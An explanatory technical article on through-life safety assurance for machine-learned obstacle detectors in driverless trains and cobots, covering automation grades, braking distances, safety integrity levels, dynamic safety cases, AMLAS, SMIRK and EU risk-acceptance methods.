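# Through-life safety assurance for learned components in driverless trains and other safety-critical robots

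## Driverless trains, learned components and how railways judge safety

A driverless train runs with nobody in the cab. Some cities have had them for decades (Vancouver's SkyTrain has carried passengers without drivers since the mid-1980s), but nearly all are metros on closed tracks. Almost every train on ordinary main lines still has a driver. Computers have long been able to start a train, hold it to a speed and stop it at a platform, but the driver is still needed to watch for people crossing the track, fallen trees and cars stuck on level crossings.

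An obstacle detector, which finds people and objects on or near the track, would take over this lookout. Engineers now tend to build it with machine learning. They record the track with cameras and other sensors, label what appears in the recordings, and train a neural network until its outputs match the labels well enough. The result is a learned component, meaning a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written code. A network still counts as a learned component if the manufacturer froze its parameters before delivery and it learns nothing more on the train. A hand-written rule such as "brake for anything 30 cm above the rail that is not on the map" does not count, even if its input comes from a sophisticated laser scanner.

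In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), two Siemens researchers, argue that traditional automation alone cannot detect obstacles for a driverless train. They also argue that nobody has yet found a practical way to fit machine learning into railway approval processes, since the railway standards do not cover the development of a trained model beyond an annex that describes the difficulties in general terms. The second claim is easy to accept, but the first is more debatable because a train that ran in Berlin in September 2026 seems to count against it.

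### Grades of Automation

Railways sort automation into five Grades of Automation (GoA). The middle columns below follow the definitions in *Safe.trAIn*, an account by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS of a project on AI in regional trains. The last column adds who or what keeps lookout.

| Grade | Driving | Staff on board | Lookout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | By hand and on sight, without automation | Driver | Driver |
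| GoA1 | By hand, with technical help in a few situations such as braking | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | Automatic between stops; the driver starts the departure and works the doors | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | Automatic; an attendant works the doors and can take over | Attendant | Nobody in the cab |
| GoA4 | Automatic; a control centre can intervene | None needed | Nobody |

The important step for obstacle detection is from GoA2 to GoA3. Kyushu Railway in Japan uses an intermediate level, known there as GoA2.5, in which an attendant sits in the cab in place of a driver, watches for obstacles and makes emergency stops. These duties are the part of the driver's job that remains once the driving is automatic.

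The grade depends on the staff that the design needs, not on who is aboard, and news reports often confuse the two. The Hamburg S-Bahn trains that the press called the first driverless trains on shared track in 2021 keep a driver in the cab whenever they carry passengers, so on those trips they are GoA2. A prototype can run as GoA4 even with a safety driver standing by.

A GoA4 metro can mostly do without an obstacle detector because its builders keep obstacles out with tunnels, viaducts, fences and platform-edge doors. Some trains also have a bar at the front that triggers the brakes on contact, which limits the damage but happens too late to protect a person. These measures work very well, but not perfectly. On 10 May 2023, part of a construction crane fell onto the Green line in Taichung, Taiwan, while a driverless train was stopped at the preceding station. The train departed as normal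 and hit the crane, and a passenger died. Staff had alerted the control centre, but braking the train remotely would have taken about 20 seconds.

It is impractical to fence and roof several thousand kilometres of regional railway to metro standard. Trains on open lines usually have drivers. The best-known exceptions are Rio Tinto's ore trains in Western Australia, which have run without drivers since 2018, but they carry no passengers and run on private lines through sparsely populated country.

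### Train protection and obstacle detection

Trains already have a computer that can overrule the driver, but it cannot deal with obstacles. This system, automatic train protection, enforces speed limits and signals. In Europe the standard form is the European Train Control System (ETCS). Trackside equipment detects which stretches of line are free of other trains, the interlocking locks the points, and the system then sends the train a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a given place. An onboard computer calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop before that place and applies the brakes if the train goes faster.

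Engineers can write all of this as conventional software because every input is something that the railway itself produces or has surveyed: the position of trains, the lie of the points, the speed limit on a curve. One can state in advance, completely, what the program must do with each combination. (Automatic train operation, or ATO, is a different program again. It does the actual driving, and train protection overrides it when necessary.)

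Those inputs do not include a person on the track. A track circuit, one common device for locating trains, works because a train's wheels and axles connect the two rails electrically. A pedestrian or a fallen tree does not connect them, so the signal stays green. Training a model from examples is attractive because nobody can list every combination of shape, posture, clothing and lighting in which a person may appear.

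The two functions divide the work. German engineers working on a driverless train for depot runs, described below, assumed ETCS in its "Full Supervision" mode, where the on-board computer has complete data on the route ahead. *AutomatedTrain* (2025), published by Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German programme for digital railways, explains that this let them exclude collisions with other trains from the obstacle detector's tasks.

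### The braking sum

A train that starts at speed $v$, runs on for a delay $t$ before the brakes bite, and then slows at a steady rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A train travelling at 160 km/h (44.4 m/s), with a 2-second delay before it brakes at 0.8 m/s², covers 89 m during the delay and 1,235 m while braking. It needs about 1.3 km and nearly a minute to stop. Unlike a car, it cannot swerve, so it can only slow down and sound its horn.

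Different braking assumptions change the stopping distance, but not by enough to save anyone. An emergency brake that decelerates the train at 1.2 m/s² shortens it to about 910 m, while wet leaves on the rail lengthen it. Speed has a much larger effect because braking distance increases with the square of speed. With the original figures, the train needs 350 m to stop from 80 km/h and about 100 m from 40 km/h.

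If a detector reliably finds a person 300 m away, a train with the same brakes can stop in time from a speed of at most about 73 km/h. A train travelling at 160 km/h would still be doing about 146 km/h when it reached them. A detector's range therefore limits the speed at which braking alone can prevent a collision, however accurate the detector is. Above that speed, detection can at most allow the train to give a warning and reduce the energy of the impact.

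People are hard to detect at long range. A person half a metre wide, seen from 1.3 km, spans about a fiftieth of a degree, or one and a half pixels in a camera image 2,000 pixels wide that covers a 30-degree view. A longer lens helps but narrows the view. Human drivers have the same trouble, especially at night, and railways have always relied mainly on people staying off the track.

### How railways put numbers on safety

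Railway engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to an accident, from the accident itself. For example, a train approaching a person on the track without braking is a hazard, and it becomes an accident only if the person fails to get out of the way. For each hazard, the railway sets a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate per operating hour that it will accept. Engineers then divide that rate among the functions that could cause the hazard.

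The share that a function receives determines its safety integrity level (SIL). The European railway standards EN 50126 and EN 50129 use four bands. The last column shows how often a fleet of 100 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would have a dangerous failure of the function.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in the fleet every |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 weeks to 2 years |
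| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 to 20 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 20 to 200 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 200 to 2,000 years |

ETCS on-board equipment is SIL 4. Each level sets a tolerable failure rate and prescribes how rigorously engineers must specify, write, review and test the function. Below SIL 1, the standards have a class called "basic integrity", with lighter requirements.

An hourly rate suits a function that is at work all the time, like speed supervision. It fits an obstacle detector less well. In most hours nobody is on the track, and a detector that had silently stopped working would do no harm until somebody was. The more natural measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails when it is needed. To get from one to the other, multiply by how often the need arises:

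$$\text{hazard rate} = \text{demands per hour} \times \text{probability of failure on demand}$$

In an invented example, a train meets a person on the track once in 5,000 hours and its detector misses one person in 1,000. The hazard rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is numerically inside the SIL 2 band. On a line where a train meets a person every 50 hours, the same detector gives a hazard rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1.

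Readers who compare industries can mistake a railway SIL for a limit on the probability of failure on demand. IEC 61508, the general standard on which the railway rules draw, sets such limits in a second SIL table, for functions that face a demand at most about once a year. The probability is between one in 100 and one in ten for SIL 1, and between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 for SIL 4. The railway standards use only the bands for hourly failure rates, so "SIL 2" alone does not determine what fraction of people a detector may miss.

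To get a train approved, the developer has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Numerical results are not enough on their own. A test report, for example, can be part of the evidence, but someone still has to argue that the tests resemble the stated use.

The stated environment, called the operational design domain (ODD), is the set of lines, speeds, weather, light and traffic in which the system is meant to work. The German specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004, as quoted by Fraunhofer IKS, defines the ODD as a set of operating conditions that includes everything in the surroundings relevant to the AI system. The ODD can differ from the conditions that the training data cover, though the two are easily confused. If the ODD excludes dense fog, the developer makes no claim about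 detection in such fog, but something must keep the train from running in it. A person lying between the rails under a grey blanket on a clear day is inside the ODD, so the developer's claim covers that person even if the training data contained no similar example.

### Where practice stands in autumn 2026

Some trams already use obstacle detection in everyday service to assist the driver. Global Railway Review describes Alstom's Obstacle Detection Assistance System, which dates from 2017 and was, according to the article, the first such system for trams to win type approval. Stereo cameras cover the track ahead, and when a pedestrian, vehicle or piece of debris appears, the system alerts the driver and can brake gently. A companion product, COMPAS, uses the tram's position and the track geometry to prevent excessive speed in curves, a function closer to train protection. The article seems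 promotional, gives no accident figures and does not explain whether the detection uses a learned component, so it is evidence of little beyond the existence of such aids.

A detector's success as a driver's aid is also poor evidence that it would be safe on a driverless train. A detector that misses one person in ten is still useful on a tram because the driver is also watching, but without a driver, that person goes undetected.

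Shadow mode is more cautious, because the detector runs in real operation but its outputs do not affect how the train is driven. Siemens' *Innovative obstacle detection system is being tested for the first time* describes such a detector on the Berlin S-Bahn, which records in the background during daily service without drivers or passengers noticing.

The most ambitious recent attempt at the whole task is AutomatedTrain, a German project that ran from July 2023 to September 2026 with about 42.6 million euros from the federal economics ministry. Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company and seven other partners chose a modest use for the technology, which was only to move empty trains between the sidings and the first or last station. They fitted two trains with nearly the same hardware but different software. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the sensors include laser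 scanners (lidar), long-range radar, ultrasonic sensors, and colour and infrared cameras.

The driverless runs used Siemens' train, a Mireo, first at the Wildenrath test centre and then at a Havelländische Eisenbahn site in Berlin-Spandau, where the partners presented it on 8 September 2026, according to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026). On command, the train powered up, ran self-tests, drove from the sidings to the platform and later parked itself, sounding its horn or braking for obstacles on the way. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), the project's trade-fair handbook, lists the conditions as a protected environment, track with ETCS, a maximum speed of 40 km/h and a safety driver on board. The project's scenario also left out passengers and level crossings. After stopping for an obstacle, the train was not meant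 to restart by itself, because the engineers judged that a person could assess the situation faster and more reliably.

A qualified driver drove the other train, a Class 430 from the Stuttgart S-Bahn, on the public network between Esslingen and Kirchheim while Bosch's detector ran in shadow mode. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026) states that the vehicle "is not authorised for driverless operation on the national rail network". Its existing authorisation remained valid only because the conversion did not affect it and the detector stayed passive.

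The handbook reports that TÜV Süd, an independent assessor, assessed the project's architecture and requirements, and that the project framework followed phases 1 to 5 of the EN 50126 life cycle. Those phases end where detailed design begins, so the assessment does not amount to approval of the detector that the partners built.

In December 2025 Digitale Schiene Deutschland wrote that, given current standards, the project planned no safety-relevant function based on AI or machine learning, which is awkward for Zeller and Schnitzer. The design compares sensor data with a digital map of the fixed infrastructure and treats everything unexpected on the track alike, without trying to identify it. This also simplifies approval. Machine learning could still be used for extras such as recognising high-visibility vests. The engineers assigned SIL 1 to detecting objects in the train's path within emergency-braking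 distance, which allows a failure rate a thousand times that of ETCS.

Conventional methods can do some obstacle detection for a driverless train. At 40 km/h the detector has to cover roughly 100 m of well-mapped track, and needlessly stopping an empty train is only a nuisance. At 160 km/h with passengers aboard, the detector has to cover a longer distance and a needless stop is more serious. Zeller and Schnitzer's claim looks much more plausible under those conditions, though AutomatedTrain did not test it.

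Marc Ludwig, who heads rail infrastructure at Siemens Mobility, concludes more broadly in Siemens' press release *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* that the project shows fully automated driving is feasible in open rail systems. That conclusion seems too strong for a demonstration on a protected site at depot speed. Elsewhere, the press release more cautiously describes groundwork for standardisation and later approval, and the Romanian news agency Mediafax said explicitly that driverless trains would not enter commercial service immediately.

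None of the partners' statements from 2026 reports an approval for driverless passenger service on an open line. The largest firm order is for Copenhagen's S-bane. Railway News' *Siemens, Stadler Confirm €3B Copenhagen S-Bane GoA4 Train Deal* (2026) reports a contract for 226 GoA4 trains, with full driverless operation due in 2033. It calls the network an open rail system, though the S-bane has its own tracks, separate from the main lines. The next project in Germany, RemODtrAIn, is limited to the depot. A Siemens-led consortium is working to combine remote control of an ICE 4 high-speed train with obstacle detection that, this time, uses AI.

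## Assurance across the whole life of a system

Trains often stay in service for thirty years or more, so one that starts running without a driver in 2033, as Copenhagen's are due to, may still carry passengers in the 2060s. Its developers have to finish the safety case before driverless service begins, so they rely on predictions about how often people will walk on the track, how well the brakes will grip in autumn and what the detector will miss.

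Through-life assurance means keeping the safety case true, and showing that it is true, from specification through operation and change to retirement. For example, an operator who cleans a dirty camera every night helps keep the safety case true, but to show that it is true, the operator must also record how dirty the camera was and what it failed to detect.

Engineers called for safety assurance throughout a system's life long before trains used neural networks. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid note that a safety case will almost inevitably need updating even if the system doesn't change, because operating experience will differ from the estimates. They quote British railway regulations of 1994, which required those who prepared a safety case to revise it "whenever it is appropriate". The British defence ministry's policy *Safety Cases* (ASEMS, 2023)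 requires procurement teams to maintain their safety cases through life, and a definition in *Safety Case Development* also covers decommissioning.

### Certification, condition monitoring and repairs after accidents

In one-off certification, an authority decides on a particular date that a particular design is acceptably safe. New British defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case for that approval, according to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins in *Safety Cases*. Afterwards, years of uneventful service can start to look like proof of safety. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert and colleagues (2022) give the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The investigators found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed it was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for thirty years. Through-life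 assurance therefore requires someone to keep looking for ways in which the safety case might be wrong, even for an old and familiar machine.

Condition monitoring tracks the state of equipment, such as the wear of a brake pad or the temperature of a bearing, so that the workshop knows when to act. It can show no faults even when the safety case is no longer valid. If a new footpath brings four times as many people onto the line, the risk quadruples even though every camera and brake still works. Equipment can also fail without invalidating the safety case, for example when a camera fails once a year and the developer assumed that failure rate.

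Kelly and McDermid mention an aviation rule that regulators added after an accident. It covers thrust reversers that deploy by mistake, as one did on a Lauda Air flight. Their railway example shows a problem that could be caught before an accident. A buzzer in British train cabs warns the driver about signals at danger, and the original safety argument depends, perhaps implicitly, on drivers responding to it. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers learn to cancel it by reflex. One of the argument's premises is then no longer true, even though no part has failed and nobody has been hurt.

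To find such a premise, engineers need to know which parts of the safety argument depend on which. Kelly and McDermid use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which shows a safety argument as a tree with claims at the top, evidence at the bottom, and assumptions and context at the side. A change in the world first affects a requirement, a piece of evidence or an item of context. In what they call the damage phase, engineers mark that item and follow the links upwards to see which claims relied on it. They can't do this for an assumption that nobody wrote down. In the recovery phase they repair the argument, which may damage another branch and start the process again.

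### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed a way to assure safety continuously. Habli's slides based on the paper, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, list four principles. Assurance should be continuous, because safety depends on operation as well as design. It should also be proactive, which means looking for precursors of hazards. Engineers should be able to compute their current confidence from operational data, which probably takes a lot of automation (Habli puts a question mark after this). They should also be able to update the argument, which stays well formed throughout but may have open tasks attached.

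The work then goes round in a cycle of four steps, shown here with a train in mind:

1. *Identify.* Engineers list the doubts in the argument, or "assurance deficits", and tie each to something measurable. If they are unsure how often people walk on the track, they might count sightings per thousand kilometres.
2. *Monitor.* The operator collects those measurements. People seen near the track are a leading indicator, and people struck are a lagging one.
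3. *Analyse.* Engineers check the measurements against thresholds and revise their confidence in every claim that depends on them.
4. *Respond.* They change the system, its surroundings or the argument, as far as possible by rules written in advance.

Habli gives two such rules. In the first, when traffic density reaches a set value, software deletes the parts of the argument that assume light traffic. This is presumably air traffic, since the 2015 paper took its example from aviation. In the second, when confidence in a claim drops below a threshold, the software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence. The first rule changes the argument without a human decision, which matters for the objection at the end of this section.

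Denney and Pai, who co-wrote the 2015 work, later worked through a numerical example from aviation in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024). An aircraft taxis by itself along a runway. A neural network estimates its position from images, and a conventional controller steers. The accident to avoid is running off the side of the runway. One safeguard switches the network off when its estimates go wrong, for instance because something obscures the centre line. This safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests (75%). Denney and Pai set an indicator for service of at most two failures in ten taxi runs.

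Suppose the operator now lets the network stay on for longer, to clear the runway faster, and the safeguard fails by its original definition in four runs out of ten. Adding these results to the old ones gives 30 successes in 42, so the safeguard's estimated success rate falls to 71%. The estimated chance of obscured markings also rises, from 5% to 6.7%. Together, these two changes raise the probability of running off the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, which is about one and a half times the approved baseline but still in the same risk category. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability rises to 24 in 100,000, or fifteen times the baseline. Engineers can detect these increases before any aircraft runs off the runway.

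Denney and Pai use the term "practical drift" for what happens when people give up safety margins in small steps that each seem harmless. This drift comes from changes inside the system, while the drift that affects learned components usually comes from outside, through changes in what the sensors record.

The example is a good argument for monitoring components instead of waiting for accidents, but its arithmetic is weaker than it looks. An unchanged safeguard, still working 75% of the time, would have about a 22% chance of failing at least four times in ten runs. The calculation also assumes that the safeguard had to act on all ten runs, while the next step assumes that the markings were obscured on only four. If the safeguard was needed only on those four, it failed every time. A railway could easily make the same mistake by counting every hour without a collision as a success for the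 obstacle detector, even though there was nobody to detect in most of those hours.

### AMLAS, a template for the argument

A safety argument needs a first version before it can be updated, and for a learned component it is far from obvious what that version should contain. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, offers a template. It has six stages, divided into 17 activities, and involves 34 artefacts, which may be documents, data sets or the model itself. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a piece of GSN with blanks that developers fill in for their own system. The six completed arguments make up the safety case for the component.

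| Stage | What the developers do | What they produce besides the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements of the whole system fall on the learned component | Requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn those into requirements that a model can pass or fail | Machine-learning safety requirements; results of checking them |
| 3. Data management | Specify, collect and check the data | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log of how the data arose; validation results |
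| 4. Model learning | Train candidate models and choose one | The model; a development log; internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | Test the model on data that had no influence on training | Verification log and results |
| 6. Model deployment | Build the model into the system and test the whole | Integration test results; a log of erroneous behaviour |

The pattern for the first stage starts from the claim that the component satisfies its share of the system's safety requirements in the defined environment. Support for this claim comes from both the development of the model and its deployment. The pattern explicitly assumes that the system's engineers allocated the right requirements, and they have to justify that assumption elsewhere.

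In Stage 2, developers translate a requirement about the world into one about a model's output, which partly resembles how engineers write requirements for complex conventional software. In the York example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians "in their correct position". The corresponding requirement for the model is that the box it draws around a pedestrian must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. Stage 3 departs further from ordinary software development because, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, the data take the place of a detailed specification. A gap in the data is then a gap in the specification, and testing on data with the same gap will not reveal it.

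Developers may have to return to earlier stages. For example, if verification shows that the model misses people against a low sun, they may need to set a stricter requirement in stage 2 and collect more images in stage 3. AMLAS covers only the learned component, mainly models trained in advance on labelled examples, and assumes that the acceptable level of risk has already been set.

### SMIRK, a complete example

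In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe what they believe was the first comprehensive application of AMLAS by anyone other than its creators. They applied it to SMIRK, which automatically brakes a car for pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and then the system applies a few hand-written rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground. The car brakes with full force only if the detection passes both checks.

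Borg and colleagues made the operational design domain as simple as they could: a single-lane country road, clear daylight with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. They still needed all 34 artefacts. Engineers from the partner organisations carried out two formal inspections, which covered the requirements and the data specification. The data, about 185 gigabytes, came from 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and spheres. They conclude that even a component for a minimal domain results in a large safety case. Much of that size seems to be fixed, though, because AMLAS prescribes the same artefacts for any domain. A harder domain would mostly need more data, more tests and longer arguments about whether they suffice.

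The simulator had eight human figures, and the model trained on three of them, all adults. The final verification used a child, a businesswoman and a construction worker that the model had not seen. This is a harder test than a random split, in which the same figure would appear in both the training and verification data.

The paper draws three lessons. Simulated data are particularly weak as negative examples, because a few geometric shapes can hardly represent everything on a road that is not a pedestrian. Measuring how well a model detects objects is less intuitive than it sounds, so a team needs training in it. The formula for choosing the best model involves trade-offs that the whole team has to agree on.

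SMIRK's numerical requirements deserve more suspicion than they get. The model has to reach 93% accuracy within 80 metres and may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance and was then confirmed to work for SMIRK. A number chosen that way reflects what the model can do, not how many missed pedestrians anyone would tolerate.

Missing pedestrians to this degree was acceptable because SMIRK assists a driver, who can still brake. Unnecessary braking was in one respect a greater concern, because the driver cannot counteract it, so SMIRK does not brake when an image looks too unfamiliar. A driverless train could hardly adopt that rule, because the person under a grey blanket from the previous section would also look unfamiliar, and there would be no driver to see them.

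### The safe MLOps process for railways

AMLAS ends when the component enters service, but someone must still fit it into a train and maintain it for decades. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) describes how a railway might do this, as part of the safe.trAIn project on regional trains. In MLOps, a software-industry practice, developers often release new versions of a model and use data from operation to improve it. The Siemens engineers add an independent safety assessment between development and operation. They expect frequent updates because no data set covers every rare situation, surroundings change, and new laws may require new tests.

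Their process joins three lifecycles. System engineering has nine stages and follows the railway standard EN 50126, from analysis of the domain to operation. Data and model have four: prepare the data, design the model, train it, verify it. Safety engineering has six, from hazard analysis to monitoring in service. The useful part is how work passes between them:

1. The system engineers specify the operational design domain. The safety engineers search it for hazards, and the data engineers use it to decide what the training and test data must cover.
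2. The data engineers hand over a trained and verified model. The system engineers combine it with the conventional software and test the result in simulation, then with the real computers and sensors.
3. Field tests begin in shadow mode. Only after success there does the new model get control of the brakes.
4. Every test adds evidence to the safety case, which an independent assessor reviews before release.
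5. In service, monitors look for situations that the developers did not foresee. The train has to cope with these at once, for example by slowing down or stopping, and the recordings go into the next round of training.

This is an outline of a process, not a report of one in use, and it explicitly leaves three questions open: how to adapt a safety case automatically when the domain or the data change, how to give an assessor the necessary documents at the end of every round, and how much of an earlier assessment may be reused. Railways today update safety-related software only every few months or years because re-assessment takes so long, so faster training would not make updates more frequent.

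The process also leaves out decommissioning, on the grounds that machine learning does not affect it. That seems right for scrapping a train, but less so for retiring a model. The operator has to make sure no train still runs the old version, and the developers may need its test records to argue that the next one is safe.

### A fragment of a safety case, and what could break it

Consider an invented driverless train that runs at up to 40 km/h. With the braking figures from the previous section, it stops in about 100 metres. Its developer makes this top claim: when somebody is on the track ahead, the train fails to stop in time at most once in a million operating hours. (People who step out at the last moment need a separate argument.)

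Two claims support it. A train meets a person on the track at most once in 2,000 hours, and it fails to stop in at most one such encounter in 500. Multiplied together, these give at most one failure in a million hours. The developer splits the one in 500 equally between two kinds of failure. In at most one encounter in 1,000, the detector fails to find the person by the time the train is 120 metres away. In at most one in 1,000, the detector works but the train does not stop within those 120 metres.

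The assurance argument is based on a test in which the detector found the person or dummy on the track at 120 metres in all 3,000 independent runs. If the detector missed one in 1,000 on average, it would have only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a miss.

| Link in the argument | Later event that would falsify it | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in a million hours is acceptable | The authority tightens the limit to one in ten million | The new rule |
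| People are on the track at most once in 2,000 hours | A school opens beside the line and it becomes once in 500 hours, so the failure rate rises to four in a million | Counts of people on the track |
| The train stops within 120 m | Wet leaves cut braking from 0.8 to 0.6 m/s², and stopping takes 125 m | Brake recordings |
| The detector misses at most one person in 1,000 | People start riding a kind of scooter that the detector takes for luggage | Only a second source that sees the people it missed |
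| The test result applies to this train | A workshop fits a camera with a different lens | Maintenance records |
| 3,000 runs without a miss support the claim | An audit finds that 300 of the runs were also training data; the other 2,700 leave a 7% chance | The audit |

In most rows, someone who compared an ordinary record with the argument would find the problem. Missed people are an exception, because if the detector overlooks somebody who then steps aside, there is no accident and the miss isn't logged. The operator therefore needs another source, such as trackside cameras or people who review a sample of the recordings.

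A similar problem affects the claim in the second row. If the operator counts people on the track with the detector itself, a worsening detector will report fewer of them, and the claim will look safer.

### Collaborative robots

Collaborative robots, or cobots, work next to people without a fence. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) observe that dynamic safety cases still have few practical applications, and they work one out for cobots. They examine how far such a case is monitorable, assessable and updatable, meaning how far engineers can measure whether a claim still holds, judge what the measurement means for the argument, and change the argument accordingly.

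The paper applies these questions to functions that limit a cobot's force or speed, or let a worker guide its arm by hand. It takes the structure of the argument from cobot standards, looks for indicators that can be drawn from the safety case and measured on the machine, and sets out basic argument patterns. It also proposes a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real robot, to reduce uncertainty and cover more situations.

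Cobots are a sensible place to start, and probably an easier one than trains, because a robot with suitable sensors can measure the force of every contact and compare it with a numerical limit. The claim about the train's stopping distance can be checked in a similar way, since every stop provides a measurement. Experience with cobots will be less help with the claim about missed people, which cannot be measured so directly.

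Updating may be harder than measuring even in a factory. Adler and Feth note that machine-readable assurance cases, which a machine could evaluate while it runs, conflict with traditional industrial automation standards. Engineers in that field commonly use dedicated protective devices, mainly sensors that evaluate their data in a fixed way.

### Can anyone assess a safety case that keeps changing?

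An independent assessor has to know what they are approving, which seems impossible if the safety case changes every week. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises a stricter traditional view, that arguments should not change often and that one needing an update after operation begins was invalid from the start.

This is too strict as a general rule. The claim that people are on the track once in 2,000 hours may be sound until someone builds a school nearby. However, the rule is partly justified for learned components. If every few weeks monitoring finds a new kind of person that the detector misses, and the line has not changed, then the developer was wrong to claim that the test data represented the line, and more retraining does not answer that criticism.

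In Denney and Pai's scheme, new measurements can change the estimates while the argument and the safeguards stay the same. An assessor can review the structure, formulas and thresholds once, then check new numbers against them. Denney and Pai also insist that the definition of a failure must not change when the operator relaxes a safeguard, because otherwise the extra failures would not be counted. When the argument itself has to change, dated versions like those of Kelly and McDermid at least give the assessor something fixed to compare.

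Developers can also prepare changes in advance. Schneider and colleagues work with formal safety arguments that contain variants, so that only the last step of certification happens at run time. For the invented train, one variant might allow 40 km/h while the detector's range is 120 metres. Another might allow 30 km/h when the range is only 60 metres, which is the distance the train needs to stop from that speed. The assessor approves both variants and the rule for switching, and the train only selects between them. However, someone has to foresee the variants, and Schneider and colleagues call the engineering complex.

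An assessor should refuse a rule that lets software widen its own permissions. Habli's traffic rule is harmless in this respect if it makes the system stop or slow down when part of the argument no longer holds. A rule that raised the speed limit after a year without accidents would automatically repeat the Nimrod mistake. It seems reasonable to let software withdraw a permission by itself but leave every extension to an independent person.

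A retrained model fits neither arrangement, because retraining casts doubt on all the evidence underlying the safety argument at once. It needs a fresh approval, and the objection to that is more about time than principle. If a developer releases a new version every four weeks and the only assessment team needs ten weeks for each, the team will assess about five of the thirteen versions released in a year.

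## How safe a learned obstacle detector must be

The developer of the fictional train promised at most one failure to stop per million operating hours, but the safety argument included no reason why that rate was acceptable. SMIRK's team took its accuracy requirement from an example and checked that the model could meet it. A railway also has to justify the risk that remains once the detector meets its requirement.

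In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 402/2013 governs that justification. It lays down a common method for assessing the risk of significant changes to the railway, and removing the driver is surely one. The company that wants the change lists the hazards and chooses, for each of them, one of three grounds for accepting the risk:

- *Code of practice.* Recognised rules already control the hazard, and the company follows them.
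- *Reference system.* A similar system already runs with an acceptable record, and the new one is at least as safe.
- *Explicit risk estimation.* The company works out how often the hazard would occur and how bad the outcome would be, and compares the result with a limit.

### What each method yields for obstacle detection

Codes of practice work well for hazards that train protection already handles. Foreste and Viacava (2025), in *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, applied all three methods to GoA3 and GoA4 trains for Europe's Rail, the EU's railway research partnership. They accepted the ETCS specifications as a code that completely controls speeding and running past the movement authority, provided somebody has entered the train's data correctly. They found no specific code for driverless running in a complex railway environment, and existing codes are usually written for trains with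 a driver.

The partners in safe.trAIn (2025) listed the same gap in obstacle detection among their main difficulties. Thomas and Conrad (2025) go further in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, finding no universal rules for safety-critical machine learning in any industry. Their finding holds only for universal rules, because they also describe a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, but a railway could not simply adopt it.

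A good code may take a long time to develop. In interviews for *Insights from Railway Professionals* by Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), people who had worked on new lines said they had assured them by following guidelines from earlier routes, which the industry updates after incidents. Driverless passenger trains on open lines have no such history.

A reference system must have the same function, interfaces and operating context as the new one. Thomas and Conrad reject driverless metros, the obvious candidate, as a general reference because metros run in a protected environment. Foreste and Viacava used metro safety analyses for inspiration but did not settle any hazard by comparison with a reference system. The other candidate is the human driver, discussed later.

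That leaves explicit estimation. The regulation, as amended in 2015, gives two starting limits for technical failures that can lead directly to an accident. The function may fail at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour if the accident could kill many people, and at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour if it would affect very few people but kill at least one.

Under these limits, the same obstacle detector has two different starting targets, depending on what it misses. Missing a pedestrian will probably kill one person, so the analysis starts at 10⁻⁷ per hour, in the SIL 2 band. For a boulder that could derail a full train, it starts at 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is SIL 4. Analysts then relax the figure if something else could prevent the failure from causing an accident.

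### The targets that people have proposed

Braband and colleagues (2023), whose work Thomas and Conrad summarise, set objectives for selected automated driving functions. Most are below SIL 3, but in exceptional cases they reach it. The allowed failure rate falls by a factor of 1,000 from the top of the SIL 1 band to the bottom of the SIL 3 band.

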